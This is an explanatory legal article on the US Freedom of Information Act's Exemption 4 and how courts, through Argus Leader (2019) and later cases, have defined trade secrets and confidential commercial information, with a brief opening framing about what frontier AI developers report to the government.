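# Freedom of Information Act Exemption 4 and the Confidentiality of What AI Developers Report to the US Government

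## What does the Freedom of Information Act require, and what is Exemption 4?

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) is a 1966 US law that lets anyone request records held by federal agencies. An agency must release the requested records unless one of nine exemptions covers them. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and certain confidential business information that companies and other outsiders have given them. Lawyers call whoever supplied the information the "submitter" and whoever requests it the "requester."

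Exemption 4 exists because regulators often need information that companies would rather keep private, and anyone, including a company's competitors, may ask a regulator for a copy. A company that expects such requests has good reason to report as little as the law allows. According to *Exemption 4*, a set of Department of Justice training slides, the exemption is meant to help the government get accurate and reliable information and to give submitters some assurance that competitors will not get it. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 2019, in a passage that the Department quotes in its guide to the exemption. The Court described FOIA as a "workable balance" between disclosure and other interests, which may include giving companies enough assurance that they will cooperate with federal programs.

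The problem is greater for the internal research of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they cannot observe a company's unreleased models or see how much of its research is now done by AI systems. A government depends heavily on what the company tells it about these matters.

### Who may ask, and who must answer

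Before 1966, the Administrative Procedure Act gave federal agencies some duty to open their records, but they could refuse "in the public interest" or for "good cause", and the Act gave requesters no way to challenge a refusal in court. *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (Barczewski, 2024), a legal overview written for Congress, recounts how legislators came to see these exceptions as the agencies' main excuse for secrecy. Congress replaced the exceptions with a closed list of exemptions and gave requesters a right to sue.

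Agencies must publish some records without being asked, such as their rules and their final decisions in individual cases. Other records must be requested, and section 552 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* lets "any person" request them. This includes corporations, associations, state governments and noncitizens, but not federal agencies. Foreign governments can generally make requests too, although US intelligence agencies may not release records to them. Requesters generally need not give a reason, and their identity generally has no bearing on what an agency may withhold, so a newspaper and a rival manufacturer that ask for the same inspection report are generally entitled to the same pages. Identity does affect fees. Journalists and academic researchers pay only for copying, while commercial requesters also pay for the search and the review.

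FOIA applies to federal agencies, which include the executive and military departments, government corporations and independent regulatory agencies. It does not apply to Congress, the federal courts, or state and local governments, although the states have their own public records laws. It covers some parts of the White House but not others. Courts have held that the National Security Council, which advises the President, is not an agency under FOIA, but that the Office of Management and Budget is, because it has substantial authority of its own. Whether FOIA covers a company's report can therefore depend on which office receives it.

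FOIA imposes no duties on companies, and nobody can use it to demand a document from a company's own files. A company's document becomes subject to FOIA only when it becomes an agency record. Under a test that the Supreme Court set in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), a document is an agency record if an agency created or obtained it and controlled it when the request came in. The Court had already held in 1980 that FOIA did not cover research data that an agency had the right to collect from a private grant recipient but had never collected. Whether an agency controls a document can be disputed. Barczewski explains that the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, weighs whether the author meant to keep control of the document, how freely the agency can use and dispose of it, how far staff have read or relied on it, and how thoroughly it has been integrated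 into the agency's files. An ordinary report that a company files and a regulator then reads and uses would seem to qualify easily as an agency record.

### Deadlines and partial release

A request must describe the records well enough for a knowledgeable employee to find them with reasonable effort. The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether to comply. It may take ten more in "unusual circumstances", such as when the request covers a very large number of records or another agency has a substantial interest in the answer. Within that time the agency must tell the requester what it expects to release and which exemptions it will claim. It may release the records later, but must do so promptly. After a refusal, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, who has 20 working days to rule. If the agency misses a deadline, the requester may sue without appealing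 first.

Agencies often miss the deadline. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) counts a record 1,707,197 requests to 117 agencies in the 2025 fiscal year. At the end of that year, 339,671 requests were past the statutory limit, 27% more than a year before, and simple requests had taken 49 days on average. Meanwhile, the FOIA workforce shrank from the equivalent of about 5,628 full-time employees to 4,823. Shaw (2026), in *Is There Anyone Who Can Respond to My FOIA Requests?*, reports that more than 600 information specialists, the staff who handle FOIA and privacy work, have resigned or lost their jobs since the second Trump administration began. Delays vary by agency. Fifty-eight agencies handled simple requests in 20 days or less on average, while the Department of Homeland Security accounts for half the backlog. Delay is unreliable protection for a submitter,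 because a requester can go to court as soon as the deadline has passed.

If only some of the information in a document is exempt, the agency must delete that information and release any "reasonably segregable portion" of the rest. It must normally mark on the released pages how much it deleted and under which exemption. According to the Department of Justice, agencies decided 824,767 requests on their substance in fiscal 2025, of which about 75% ended in partial release, 19% in full release and 6% in complete denial. Those figures cover all kinds of records, most of them unrelated to business secrets, but a company that files a long report should expect the agency to review it passage by passage if someone requests it.

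The exemptions permit an agency to withhold information. They do not by themselves oblige it to, although other laws sometimes forbid release.

### What happens in court

When a requester sues, the judge decides the matter afresh (*de novo*), without deferring to the agency's earlier decision, and the agency must prove that an exemption applies. Judges apply these rules somewhat less strictly where national security is at stake. They may read the disputed records in private, but generally do so only in exceptional cases. A requester who substantially prevails can ask the court to order the government to pay reasonable legal fees.

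The requester, however, has to argue about documents that only the other side has seen. The usual remedy is a Vaughn index, named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 D.C. Circuit decision. In it, the agency describes each withheld record, names the exemption it claims, and explains why that exemption applies to the particular part withheld. The index gives the requester specific claims to challenge and often spares the judge from reading every record. Agencies may also rely on sworn statements from officials, if the statements are reasonably specific and no evidence contradicts them or points to bad faith.

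### The text of Exemption 4

Four of the other exemptions can also bear on what companies tell the government:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information about national defence or foreign policy.
- Exemption 3 covers information that a separate statute specifically shields from disclosure.
- Exemption 5 covers memoranda and letters within or between agencies that would be privileged in litigation, such as internal deliberations and legal advice.
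- Exemption 8 covers examination, operating and condition reports for the agencies that supervise financial institutions.

Exemption 4 has two categories. It protects trade secrets as such, and it protects "commercial or financial information" if an agency obtained it from a person and it is also "privileged or confidential". Exemption 4 made up 0.68% of the exemptions agencies cited in fiscal 2025, compared with 61% for the two exemptions that protect personal privacy.

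"Trade secret" has a narrower meaning under Exemption 4 than in much of private business law. The leading case began in February 1979, when the Public Citizen Health Research Group, a nonprofit consumer organisation, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for safety data that manufacturers had to submit on intraocular lenses, which surgeons implant after removing cataracts. The data included several thousand reports of adverse reactions. The FDA released some of it and withheld the rest as trade secrets, using a definition from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of private law. Under that definition, almost any undisclosed information that gives a business an advantage over its competitors can qualify.

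In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration*, Edwards (1983), writing for the D.C. Circuit, rejected the Restatement's definition of a trade secret. His best argument was that treating every competitively useful fact as a trade secret leaves almost nothing for the statute's words "commercial or financial information" to cover. At the hearing, the government's lawyer could not think of any such information that would not also be a trade secret. Edwards added that the definition was made for private disputes, such as those over departing employees who take a firm's methods with them, and was poorly suited to decisions about public access.

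Under his narrower definition, a trade secret is a plan, formula, process or device that a business keeps secret, that has commercial value, and that the business uses to make or otherwise prepare goods for trade. It must also be "the end product of either innovation or substantial effort". He also required a direct relationship between the information and the productive process. The lens reports easily failed this test because a record of complications in patients has at most a tangential connection to how a company makes the lens.

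The manufacturers lost on the definition of trade secrets, but Edwards still upheld most of the withholding under the exemption's second category. He found that the reports were commercial information because the companies needed safety data to win approval for their products. He sent seven documents back to the lower court to reconsider. A narrow definition of trade secrets therefore does not by itself make a company's files public, but it moves most business information into the second category, where the agency has more to prove.

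The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit adopted the definition in 1990, and the FDA, which had argued unsuccessfully against it, later put nearly the same wording into its own rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Trade secrets and commercial or financial information which is privileged or confidential* (2012). The difference between how a company makes a product and what the product does matters a great deal in practice. In cases that the Department of Justice has collected, courts accepted as trade secrets the manufacturing processes of drugs, the quantities of menthol in particular brands of cigarette, and the blueprints of an aircraft first built in 1935. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit refused to treat the features and performance of airbags as trade secrets, because that information concerned the finished product. Courts have also refused to treat the research designs of noncommercial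 scientists as trade secrets. The Department of Justice lists software among the places where an agency may find trade secrets.

The second category is much larger, and the great majority of Exemption 4 cases turn on it. Information belongs to it if it is

1. commercial or financial,
2. obtained from a person, which includes a company, and
3. privileged or confidential.

An agency must prove all three. The last has caused the most difficulty. FOIA does not define "confidential", and in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the definition that courts had used for more than 40 years.

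## How did the Supreme Court change the meaning of "confidential" in 2019?

From 1974 to 2019, information that a company had to give the government usually counted as confidential only if its release would harm the company's competitive position or the government's ability to obtain information. The Supreme Court dropped that condition in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), usually called *Argus Leader*. The test is now whether the company keeps the information private and, perhaps, whether the government promised to do the same.

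The new test resembles the oldest ones. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute*, the first appeals courts to interpret the exemption looked at how the submitter and the government had treated the information. In 1969 the Ninth Circuit looked for an express or implied government promise of confidentiality. In 1971 the D.C. Circuit considered whether the submitter would customarily have kept the information from the public and whether the government had agreed to keep it confidential.

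### The harm test of 1974

The harm requirement came from a dispute over the finances of companies that ran concessions in the national parks. The National Parks and Conservation Association asked the Department of the Interior for audits of the companies' books and the annual financial statements they filed with the National Park Service. The Department refused, and a trial judge upheld the refusal because companies would not generally make such records public.

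In *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton*, Tamm (1974), writing for the D.C. Circuit, accepted that finding but held that a court also had to find that secrecy served Congress's purpose in writing the exemption. He looked for that purpose in the hearings, debates and committee reports of the 1960s. Senator Humphrey had warned that publication would seriously jeopardise the Bureau of Labor Statistics' sources of information. Broadcasters, who had to file business information with their regulator, feared that competitors would exploit it. Tamm concluded that Congress wanted to encourage people to provide information voluntarily and to protect those who were required to provide it.

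From these purposes he derived a test. Commercial or financial information was confidential if disclosure was likely to do either of two things:

1. "impair the Government's ability to obtain necessary information in the future", or
2. substantially harm the competitive position of whoever had supplied it.

Judge Tamm left open whether other government interests could make information confidential. Later courts decided that they could, and protected information whose release would make an agency's programs less effective.

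The concession companies had to hand over their accounts to operate in the parks, so Tamm presumed that the government would keep receiving the accounts even if it published them. The remaining question was whether publication would harm the companies competitively. The Association argued that they faced no competition, because each held a monopoly for the length of its contract and had a preference when the contract came up for renewal. Tamm called this argument "very compelling", but he sent the case back so that the government could try to show harm, for instance to a company's business outside the parks.

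The legislative history behind the test was incomplete. A 1964 Senate bill covered information "customarily privileged or confidential", but the next version dropped "customarily", and Tamm noted that nobody had explained why. In his presumption about compulsory filings, he also considered only whether the reports would keep arriving, not whether they would be as frank once their authors expected the public to read them. The loss of frankness may be small for audited accounts, but it is probably much larger for reports in which employees describe their own mistakes, which the D.C. Circuit soon had to deal with.

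### Candour and the nuclear safety reports

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose members include every operator of a US nuclear power plant. INPO collected and analysed information about plant safety problems and circulated its reports within the industry. Buckley (1992) explained in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* that INPO needed "candid comments and evaluations" from plant employees to compile these reports. INPO also gave the reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on the explicit understanding that the NRC would not pass them on without INPO's consent.

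In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for the reports. The NRC refused, arguing that they were a unique source of information that helped it function and that publishing them would impair its ability to obtain more from INPO.

This was hard to reconcile with the 1974 test, because the NRC had the power to compel the submission of such information. Tamm's presumption suggests that publishing a report doesn't endanger the supply of information if the regulator can demand it. The argument from candour is that a regulator can compel a report but might learn less from it if the public can read it too. An engineer who expects only colleagues and the regulator to read an account of a near miss may describe what went wrong and who misjudged it. If anyone can obtain the account, the engineer has reason to write less, and INPO has reason to edit it more heavily or stop sharing it.

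The argument is plausible, but the NRC had trouble proving it. The Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) traces the case through the courts. In 1986 the trial court accepted that publication would impair the NRC's ability to acquire the information. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit reversed the next year and asked for evidence of exactly how the quality of the reports would suffer. The trial court then ruled for the NRC again, this time mainly because the reports mattered to the agency's efficiency and effectiveness. Part of its reasoning, according to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991), was that disclosure would create "antagonism". When the case returned to the D.C. Circuit in 1991, a panel still found the evidence insufficient in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, an opinion written by Edwards. However,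 two of the three judges suggested that the full court should reconsider the 1974 test.

The full court did so in August 1992. By seven votes to four, it kept the harm test, largely out of respect for precedent, but limited it to information that submitters must provide. For information provided voluntarily, Buckley announced a simpler rule, under which Exemption 4 applies whenever the submitter does not customarily publish that kind of information. The INPO reports met that condition.

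The majority justified the distinction by pointing to the different interests involved in each kind of submission. The government wants volunteered information to remain available, and it wants information that companies have to report to remain reliable. A company that reports under compulsion wants to avoid commercial injury, while one that volunteers information has an interest in keeping it private "for whatever reason".

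The NRC therefore won without supplying the evidence that two panels had found missing. The Department of Justice noted at the time that the INPO reports might not have satisfied the 1974 test. Under the new rule, nobody had to show that publication would make engineers less frank or that INPO would stop sharing. The majority treated the risk as inherent in voluntary reporting. Lawyers can cite the decision for the legal importance of candour, but it provides little evidence that secrecy makes people more candid.

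Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge of the D.C. Circuit, wrote the dissent, and Edwards was among the three judges who joined her. According to ELR's digest of the decision, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), they objected that the rule departed from precedent, conflicted with FOIA's predominant purpose of disclosure, and ignored the character of the information. The last objection answers the argument from candour most directly, because a rule that depends only on the submitter's habits protects a dull technical notice as fully as an employee's confession, even if publishing the notice would discourage nobody from being candid.

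The public also had an interest in these reports. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that about 12 times in two years the NRC had not issued a public notice of a potential safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry. The public might not have known about these problems even though the plants did.

The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 1993. In the D.C. Circuit, "confidential" now had one meaning for information that submitters had to give the government and another for information they gave voluntarily.

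### A request for food-stamp sales

The dispute that ended this arrangement began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture for five years of data on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. The newspaper wanted the name and address of every participating store and the value of the benefits each store redeemed each year. The Department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the redemption figures.

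The Department first relied on Exemption 3 and a statute that protects some SNAP data. The trial court agreed, but in 2014 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit held that the statute did not cover the figures. The Department then invoked Exemption 4, arguing that publishing the figures would probably cause the stores substantial competitive harm.

The trial court heard evidence on that question for two days. Representatives of three retail chains and an officer of a grocers' association testified that stores do not disclose their SNAP figures. The Department offered no specific evidence about the practices of the many other retailers on its list. In 2016 the judge found the predictions of competitive harm speculative and ordered the Department to release the figures.

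The Department decided not to appeal, which would have let the newspaper get its data. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade group for grocery retailers, then intervened and appealed to the Eighth Circuit. It asked the court to set aside the 1974 test and use the dictionary meaning of "confidential". The Eighth Circuit refused and ruled for the newspaper in 2018, but the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in January 2019.

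Before interpreting the exemption, the Court had to decide whether the trade group had standing, meaning an injury that a ruling in its favour would remedy. The newspaper argued that it did not, because Exemption 4 only permits an agency to withhold records, so the agency could still choose to publish even if the grocers won. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court found standing because the government had stated unequivocally that it "will not disclose" the figures unless the trial court's order compelled it to, and because publication would probably cause the stores at least some financial injury in a highly competitive industry. A submitter therefore depends heavily on the agency, since winning helped the grocers only because the agency intended to withhold the figures.

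### Justice Gorsuch's reading of the word

The Court ruled for the grocers on 24 June 2019 by six votes to three. Justice Gorsuch wrote the opinion, and Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Thomas, Alito, Kagan and Kavanaugh joined it.

FOIA does not define "confidential", so Gorsuch started from the word's ordinary meaning in 1966, when Congress enacted the law. A 1963 Webster's dictionary defined it as "private" or "secret". From other dictionaries of the period, he drew two conditions that information shared with someone else might have to meet to count as confidential. The first is that the person sharing it customarily keeps it private, or at least closely held. The second is that the person receiving it gives some assurance that it will stay secret.

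Gorsuch held that submitters must keep information private for it to count as confidential, because an owner who hands it out freely can hardly call it confidential. The grocers easily met this condition. The trial evidence had not proved competitive harm, but the grocers' unchallenged testimony was enough to show that stores customarily keep the figures private. The Department had also assured retailers, in regulations going back to 1978, that it would keep store-level figures private.

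Gorsuch found no "substantial competitive harm" requirement in the dictionaries or the early cases. He wrote that Tamm had arrived at it by turning to legislative history before examining the statute's text and structure, and had then taken only "a selective tour" through that history. He called the result a relic of a "bygone era of statutory construction". He also argued against the 1974 decision by citing the 1992 one, in which the D.C. Circuit had itself returned to something like the ordinary meaning for voluntary submissions. He saw no persuasive reason to give one statutory term "two such radically different constructions".

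The newspaper tried to save the harm requirement on other grounds, and the Department of Justice sets out how the Court dealt with each of them:

- The newspaper argued that "confidential commercial information" was an established legal term for information whose release would cause substantial competitive harm. Gorsuch replied that this phrase does not appear in Exemption 4, and that the newspaper had rearranged the text to create it.
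- It argued that Congress had endorsed the 1974 test by using similar wording in later statutes. He answered that later statutes reveal nothing about what Congress understood in 1966.
- It argued that courts should read FOIA's exemptions narrowly. He held that exemptions deserve a "fair reading", and that judges may neither expand them beyond their terms nor add limits that the terms do not contain.

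This last answer does not fit easily with the Court's earlier decisions. Fenster points out in *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption* that the dissenters could cite earlier statements by the Court that called for narrow readings. Fenster also notes that the majority considered only the text, whereas in *Milner*, an earlier FOIA case, the Court had used legislative purpose as a secondary justification.

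Gorsuch's argument against the 1974 test is strong. The ordinary meaning of "confidential" does not suggest a threshold of *substantial* harm to *competitive* position, and Tamm plainly built that threshold from what he took to be Congress's aims. The dictionary definitions are weaker support for any particular replacement. They included more than one sense of the word, and Gorsuch did not have to choose between them because the grocers' information fit both.

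That explains the careful wording of the holding. Commercial or financial information is "confidential" under Exemption 4 "at least where"

1. its owner "both customarily and actually" keeps it private, and
2. the government received it "under an assurance of privacy".

The words "at least where" mean that these conditions are sufficient together, but the Court did not say that both are necessary. The summary of the holding on SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) omits the qualification "at least", while the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) keeps it.

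Gorsuch asked whether privately held information can lose its confidential character if a company gives it to the government without any assurance of privacy, but he declined to answer. The Court also did not decide whether an assurance, if the law requires one, may be implied. But it quoted with approval the Ninth Circuit's 1969 reference to an "express or implied promise", which the Department of Justice reads as a sign that an implied assurance can be enough. Lower courts have had to address these open questions.

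The ruling ended a harm test that was 45 years old. Decisions before that test had looked to custom and promises, much as the Supreme Court now does, so the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Food Marketing Institute* overstates the change a little when it says the ruling upended more than fifty years of doctrine. The ruling put the word "customarily", which the Senate's drafters had dropped without explanation, back at the centre of the exemption.

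### Justice Breyer's alternative

No justice defended the 1974 test as it stood. Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, agreed that it "goes too far". He accepted both of the majority's conditions but wanted to add a third, that release must "cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests". Ginsburg had also objected to a test based on custom 27 years earlier, when she sat on a different court.

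Breyer's threshold is lower than Tamm's because the harm must be genuine but need not be substantial, and it need not come through competition. A park concessioner with a monopoly could in principle meet Breyer's condition by showing a noncompetitive injury to its business. Embarrassment alone would not be enough. Breyer inferred this from the words "commercial" and "financial", which suggest that Congress had economic injuries in mind.

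Breyer argued that "confidential" can describe the nature of information as well as how its holders treat it. Gorsuch replied that the definitions Breyer cited came from the classification of national security secrets and had no bearing on business records. Breyer's argument from purpose is harder to dismiss. FOIA exists to give people information they cannot get otherwise, and people who want public information "use Google" instead of filing a request. Almost everything people request from a company's filings is therefore unpublished, and a test that depends on the company's own secrecy will exclude very little of it from Exemption 4.

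Breyer thought the government's promise was no better as a safeguard, because Congress designed FOIA to take away officials' power to decide alone what the public may see. He described the law as a tool for examining the relationship between government and business, and said it should not become "unavailable whenever government and business wish it so". Under the majority's test, a report is confidential if the company keeps it private and the regulator promises to do the same, even if its release would hurt no one.

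The majority's rule has some limits. A company cannot claim secrecy for commercial information that it shares freely. An agency can also say in advance that it will publish what it receives, and the Department of Justice considers information no longer confidential if the submitter had notice that the agency would release it. But these limits don't really answer Breyer's objection, because they leave the decision to the agency and the company and give no say to the requester, who may have the best reason to distrust both.

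Gorsuch treated the objection as a policy argument about the benefits of broad disclosure, and replied with the passage about a "workable balance", a phrase he borrowed from Breyer himself. The passage's appeal to companies' cooperation is a more general form of the argument from candour, again with little proof. Gorsuch wrote that the Department had made its promises to retailers "presumably" to induce them to join SNAP and provide useful information. The Court did not find that any store would leave the program, or report less accurately, if the figures became public.

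Breyer's own test gave little weight to candour. He expressed no opinion on whether genuine harm to a *government* interest would be enough, because the case did not raise the question. Receiving less candid reports would harm a regulator in this way, so it is unclear how the INPO reports would have fared under his test. Congress had already added a separate foreseeable harm requirement to FOIA in 2016, which applies even to records that meet the majority's definition.

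### The same sales figures under each test

The practical effect of these decisions is easiest to see with a single record, such as one grocery store's SNAP redemptions for one year.

| Test | What the agency must show | Result for the store's figures |
|---|---|---|
| *National Parks* (1974) | Disclosure would probably impair the government's supply of information or substantially harm the store's competitive position. | The agency must release them. The trial judge found the alleged harm speculative. |
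| *Critical Mass* (1992) | For required information, the same as in 1974. For volunteered information, only that the store does not customarily publish it. | The agency must release them if the store had to supply them, but may withhold them if the store volunteered them. |
| *Argus Leader* (2019), majority | It is enough that the store customarily and actually keeps the figures private and that the government gave an assurance of privacy. | The agency may withhold them. |
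| *Argus Leader* (2019), Breyer | Both of the majority's conditions, and genuine harm to the store's economic or business interests. | Undecided. Breyer would have sent the case back for a finding on harm. |

The 1992 test gives opposite results for identical figures depending on whether they were supplied voluntarily, which can be hard to decide. A store chooses whether to join SNAP, so anything it supplies could be considered voluntary. But the park concessioners had also chosen their business, and Tamm treated their filings as compulsory because they could not operate in the parks without submitting them. The courts that heard the newspaper's case before 2019 likewise applied the harm test to the stores' figures.

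Breyer's test might well have produced the same outcome as the majority's. In considering standing, the Court found that publication would probably cause the stores some financial injury and help competitors win their customers, which sounds much like genuine harm to a business interest. The two approaches would differ more over information a company keeps private out of habit or because it is embarrassing.

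The ruling most affected reports that companies must submit. Before 2019, an agency had to predict the consequences of releasing them and defend that prediction in court, as the Department of Agriculture had tried and failed to do. An agency can now rely on evidence of how the company and the government have treated the information, which is usually much easier to obtain.

By contrast, the ruling may have slightly weakened protection for volunteered information. Under the 1992 rule, such information was confidential if the submitter customarily kept it from the public, even if the government had promised nothing. If courts decide that Exemption 4 always requires an assurance of privacy, a company that volunteers a report without one will be worse off than it would have been in the D.C. Circuit before 2019.

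## What has to be shown today before a company's record can be withheld?

Unless a record contains a trade secret, an agency relying on Exemption 4 must prove that the information is commercial or financial, came from a person, and is confidential or privileged. *Argus Leader* made confidentiality much easier to prove but did not change the other requirements. Briefing Papers (2022), a survey for practising lawyers, notes that "commercial or financial" has since become the central issue in many lower-court cases.

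Agencies usually try to prove these points with sworn declarations, and several have lost because their declarations were too thin.

### Commercial information

For decades, it was easy to show that a record was "commercial". In 1978 the Second Circuit held that the word covers anything "pertaining or relating to or dealing with commerce", and the Department of Justice reports that courts have had little difficulty applying it to information about business or trade. The submitter need not seek a profit. INPO was a nonprofit, but its safety reports were commercial because they concerned utilities that sold electricity.

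The D.C. Circuit set a clearer limit in a dispute over execution drugs. In July 2019 the federal government announced that it would resume executions using a single drug, pentobarbital. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked the Bureau of Prisons for its records on buying the drug. The Bureau withheld the names of the companies that made and tested the drug. The Bureau argued that the names were commercial information because companies linked to executions face harassment and bad publicity, and can lose business or be driven out of the market as a result.

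Judge Pillard rejected this argument in the D.C. Circuit's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023). She held that information must be commercial "in and of itself", meaning it must pertain to the exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. Commercial harm from disclosure can help confirm that information is commercial, but harm alone is not enough. She noted that Congress wrote the consequences of disclosure into the exemptions for personal privacy and law enforcement, but not into Exemption 4. She also objected that the Bureau's theory would turn public scrutiny into a reason for secrecy, because a contractor and an agency could hide almost anything controversial by agreeing to keep it secret.

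Pillard sent the case back because the Bureau had argued only from the consequences, and she did not decide whether the names were commercial. The government won 14 months later. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the later ruling, *Citizens for Resp. & Ethics in Wash. v. DOJ* (2024), Judge Friedrich held that the names were commercial because they appeared in government contracts and so revealed who had sold what to whom. In a similar case seven months earlier, summarised in the Department's *BuzzFeed, Inc. v. DOJ* (2023), Judge Chutkan had found the government's evidence about its suppliers' names too unspecific. She wanted the government to explain the link to commerce, which Friedrich thought the contracts themselves established. The 2023 appeal may therefore change how agencies argue more than what they can withhold.

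The Ninth Circuit's limit has had more effect. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit news organisation, asked the Department of Labor for reports in which federal contractors counted their employees by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity. The Department released the reports of contractors that did not object but withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 contractors that did. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), Judge Johnstone ruled for the Center, holding that information is commercial only if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit.

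The Department's best example was Allied Universal, which sells security guards' time. The Department argued that the number of guards the company employs determines how many hours it can sell. Johnstone replied that the company's sales and profits also depend on schedules, wages, work locations and overheads, which the reports did not contain. He found the connection between the headcount and the company's trade too indirect. The argument that a diverse workforce helps a company innovate and recruit was even weaker.

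Johnstone considered only what the headcount figures revealed on their own, although competitors often work from incomplete facts and a rival might learn something useful about Allied Universal's capacity from them. He also rejected the trial judge's view that commercial information must have commercial value, so a company does not have to show that its sales figures would be worth anything to a rival.

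The Second Circuit may still be more generous. In *Bloomberg L.P. v. United States Postal Service* (2024), it allowed the Postal Service to withhold change-of-address data as "information of a commercial nature". However, it was applying a postal statute through Exemption 3, so the ruling is only indirect evidence of how it would read Exemption 4.

Information about a company's own product usually qualifies easily as commercial. The Sixth Circuit's *Energy and Policy Institute v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026) concerned the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electric utility, and its dealings with two industry groups that a law firm coordinated. Judge Larsen held that the firm's updates on climate regulation were commercial because the firm sells legal advice, and that the groups' membership lists were commercial because they were the firm's client lists. She held the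 same about the coverage dates and insured facilities in TVA's insurance policy, but not about the name of the insurer's negotiator. TVA's lawyer could defend redacting the name only by saying that "the submitter said it was confidential commercial information."

According to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026), a trial court likewise ruled in August 2026 that the government could withhold parts of an accounting methodology and a production plan that Tyson Foods had submitted to get approval for climate-friendly beef labels. The court treated the withheld material as both trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

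### Safety, compliance and research

Records of how a company behaves or what it studies are harder to classify than records of what it sells. Reports of safety problems often count as commercial if they describe how a company's products or plants performed, as the lens and INPO reports did.

*Chicago Tribune v. FAA* (1998) reached the opposite result for records of medical emergencies on passenger flights. The judge called the emergencies "chance events" and held that an event does not become commercial information just because it occurs during a commercial operation. Under these rulings, a complication from a lens is commercial information, but a passenger's sudden illness is not. The distinction may be hard to apply before anyone knows whether the company's product or conduct contributed to the event.

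Courts have disagreed about whether information on a company's compliance program, the internal system it uses to obey the law, is commercial. In *Tokar v. DOJ* (2018), a Washington trial court held that a description of how a company implemented its program was commercial because the company had a "commercial interest" in it. In *New York Times v. DOJ* (2021), a New York trial court refused to treat the design, implementation and repair of Volkswagen's program as commercial because the government had not shown that this material was intertwined with commercial information such as sales figures or marketing plans.

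Differences in what the records contained may explain some of the disagreement. The Department of Justice cites another Washington ruling, from 2017, that protected compliance reports describing specific transactions, bids and business partners. A New York court would probably be more willing to protect a report of that kind than a general account of training and oversight. *Tokar* also predates the CREW decision, so a company that relies on it today should expect to explain what the information reveals about its trade, not only why the company cares about it.

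In *Public Citizen v. HHS* (2013), the judge accepted that news of a closed investigation might embarrass a company or damage its reputation, but held that this did not make the information commercial. The judge also rejected as "plainly incorrect" a company's argument that every record connected with any part of its business was commercial. The ruling did treat some records of business processes and decisions as commercial, so embarrassing material can still qualify if it also describes how the business operates.

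Whether research information counts as commercial depends largely on whether the researcher has a commercial purpose. *Washington Research Project v. Department of Health, Education and Welfare* (1974) concerned research designs in applications for federal grants. The government argued that early disclosure would let rivals steal a scientist's ideas and take the career rewards of publishing first. The D.C. Circuit said that "it defies common sense to pretend that the scientist is engaged in trade" and held that competition for professional recognition is not commerce.

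The court said scientists with a real business interest could still qualify. In *Cooper v. Department of the Navy* (2007), the judge treated a professor's research as commercial because he had applied for patents and formed a for-profit company. Work that a company does to influence policy may not qualify, even if the company has money at stake. In 2003 a New York court refused to protect such material because nothing showed that the submitter had produced it for any purpose other than advocacy to an agency.

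### Information obtained from a person

Exemption 4 requires that information be obtained from a "person", a term that includes corporations, banks, state governments, foreign agencies and Native American tribes, but not federal agencies. The information may concern someone other than the submitter, and it still qualifies if an agency told the submitter how to compile it. Companies' own reports therefore seldom fail this requirement. Disputes usually arise over what agency staff write after reading those reports.

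An agency's summary of company data can qualify as information "obtained from a person." Appeals courts have protected a contractor's information in a government audit and a ratio that an agency calculated from employers' figures. An agency's comments can also qualify if they would reveal what the company submitted. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* describes one such dispute over documents that Boeing gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to have the 737 Max recertified after two crashes. A trial court held in 2021 that the FAA's comments qualified because they included Boeing's information and could let readers work out more of it, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in 2023.

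An agency's claim that it can withhold a record weakens as it adds more of its own work to what a company submitted. The Sixth Circuit repeated an earlier court's warning that Exemption 4 may not cover information that an agency has "substantially reformulated". In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. HHS* (1999), a trial court ordered the release of an audit because the government had written its own analysis instead of summarising what it had received.

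An early attempt to withhold the results of government tests on companies' products failed in *Consumers Union v. VA* (1969). The Veterans Administration had tested hearing aids using its own staff and equipment, and the court held that it had obtained the hearing aids from outside, but not the test results. In 2004, however, the Ninth Circuit let the Department of Agriculture withhold its inspectors' observations of the weight, colour, size, sugar content and moisture of a company's raisins. These rulings are hard to reconcile, because in both cases government staff examined a company's goods and recorded what they found. The raisin decision comes from a higher court, but the hearing-aid decision fits the word "obtained" better.

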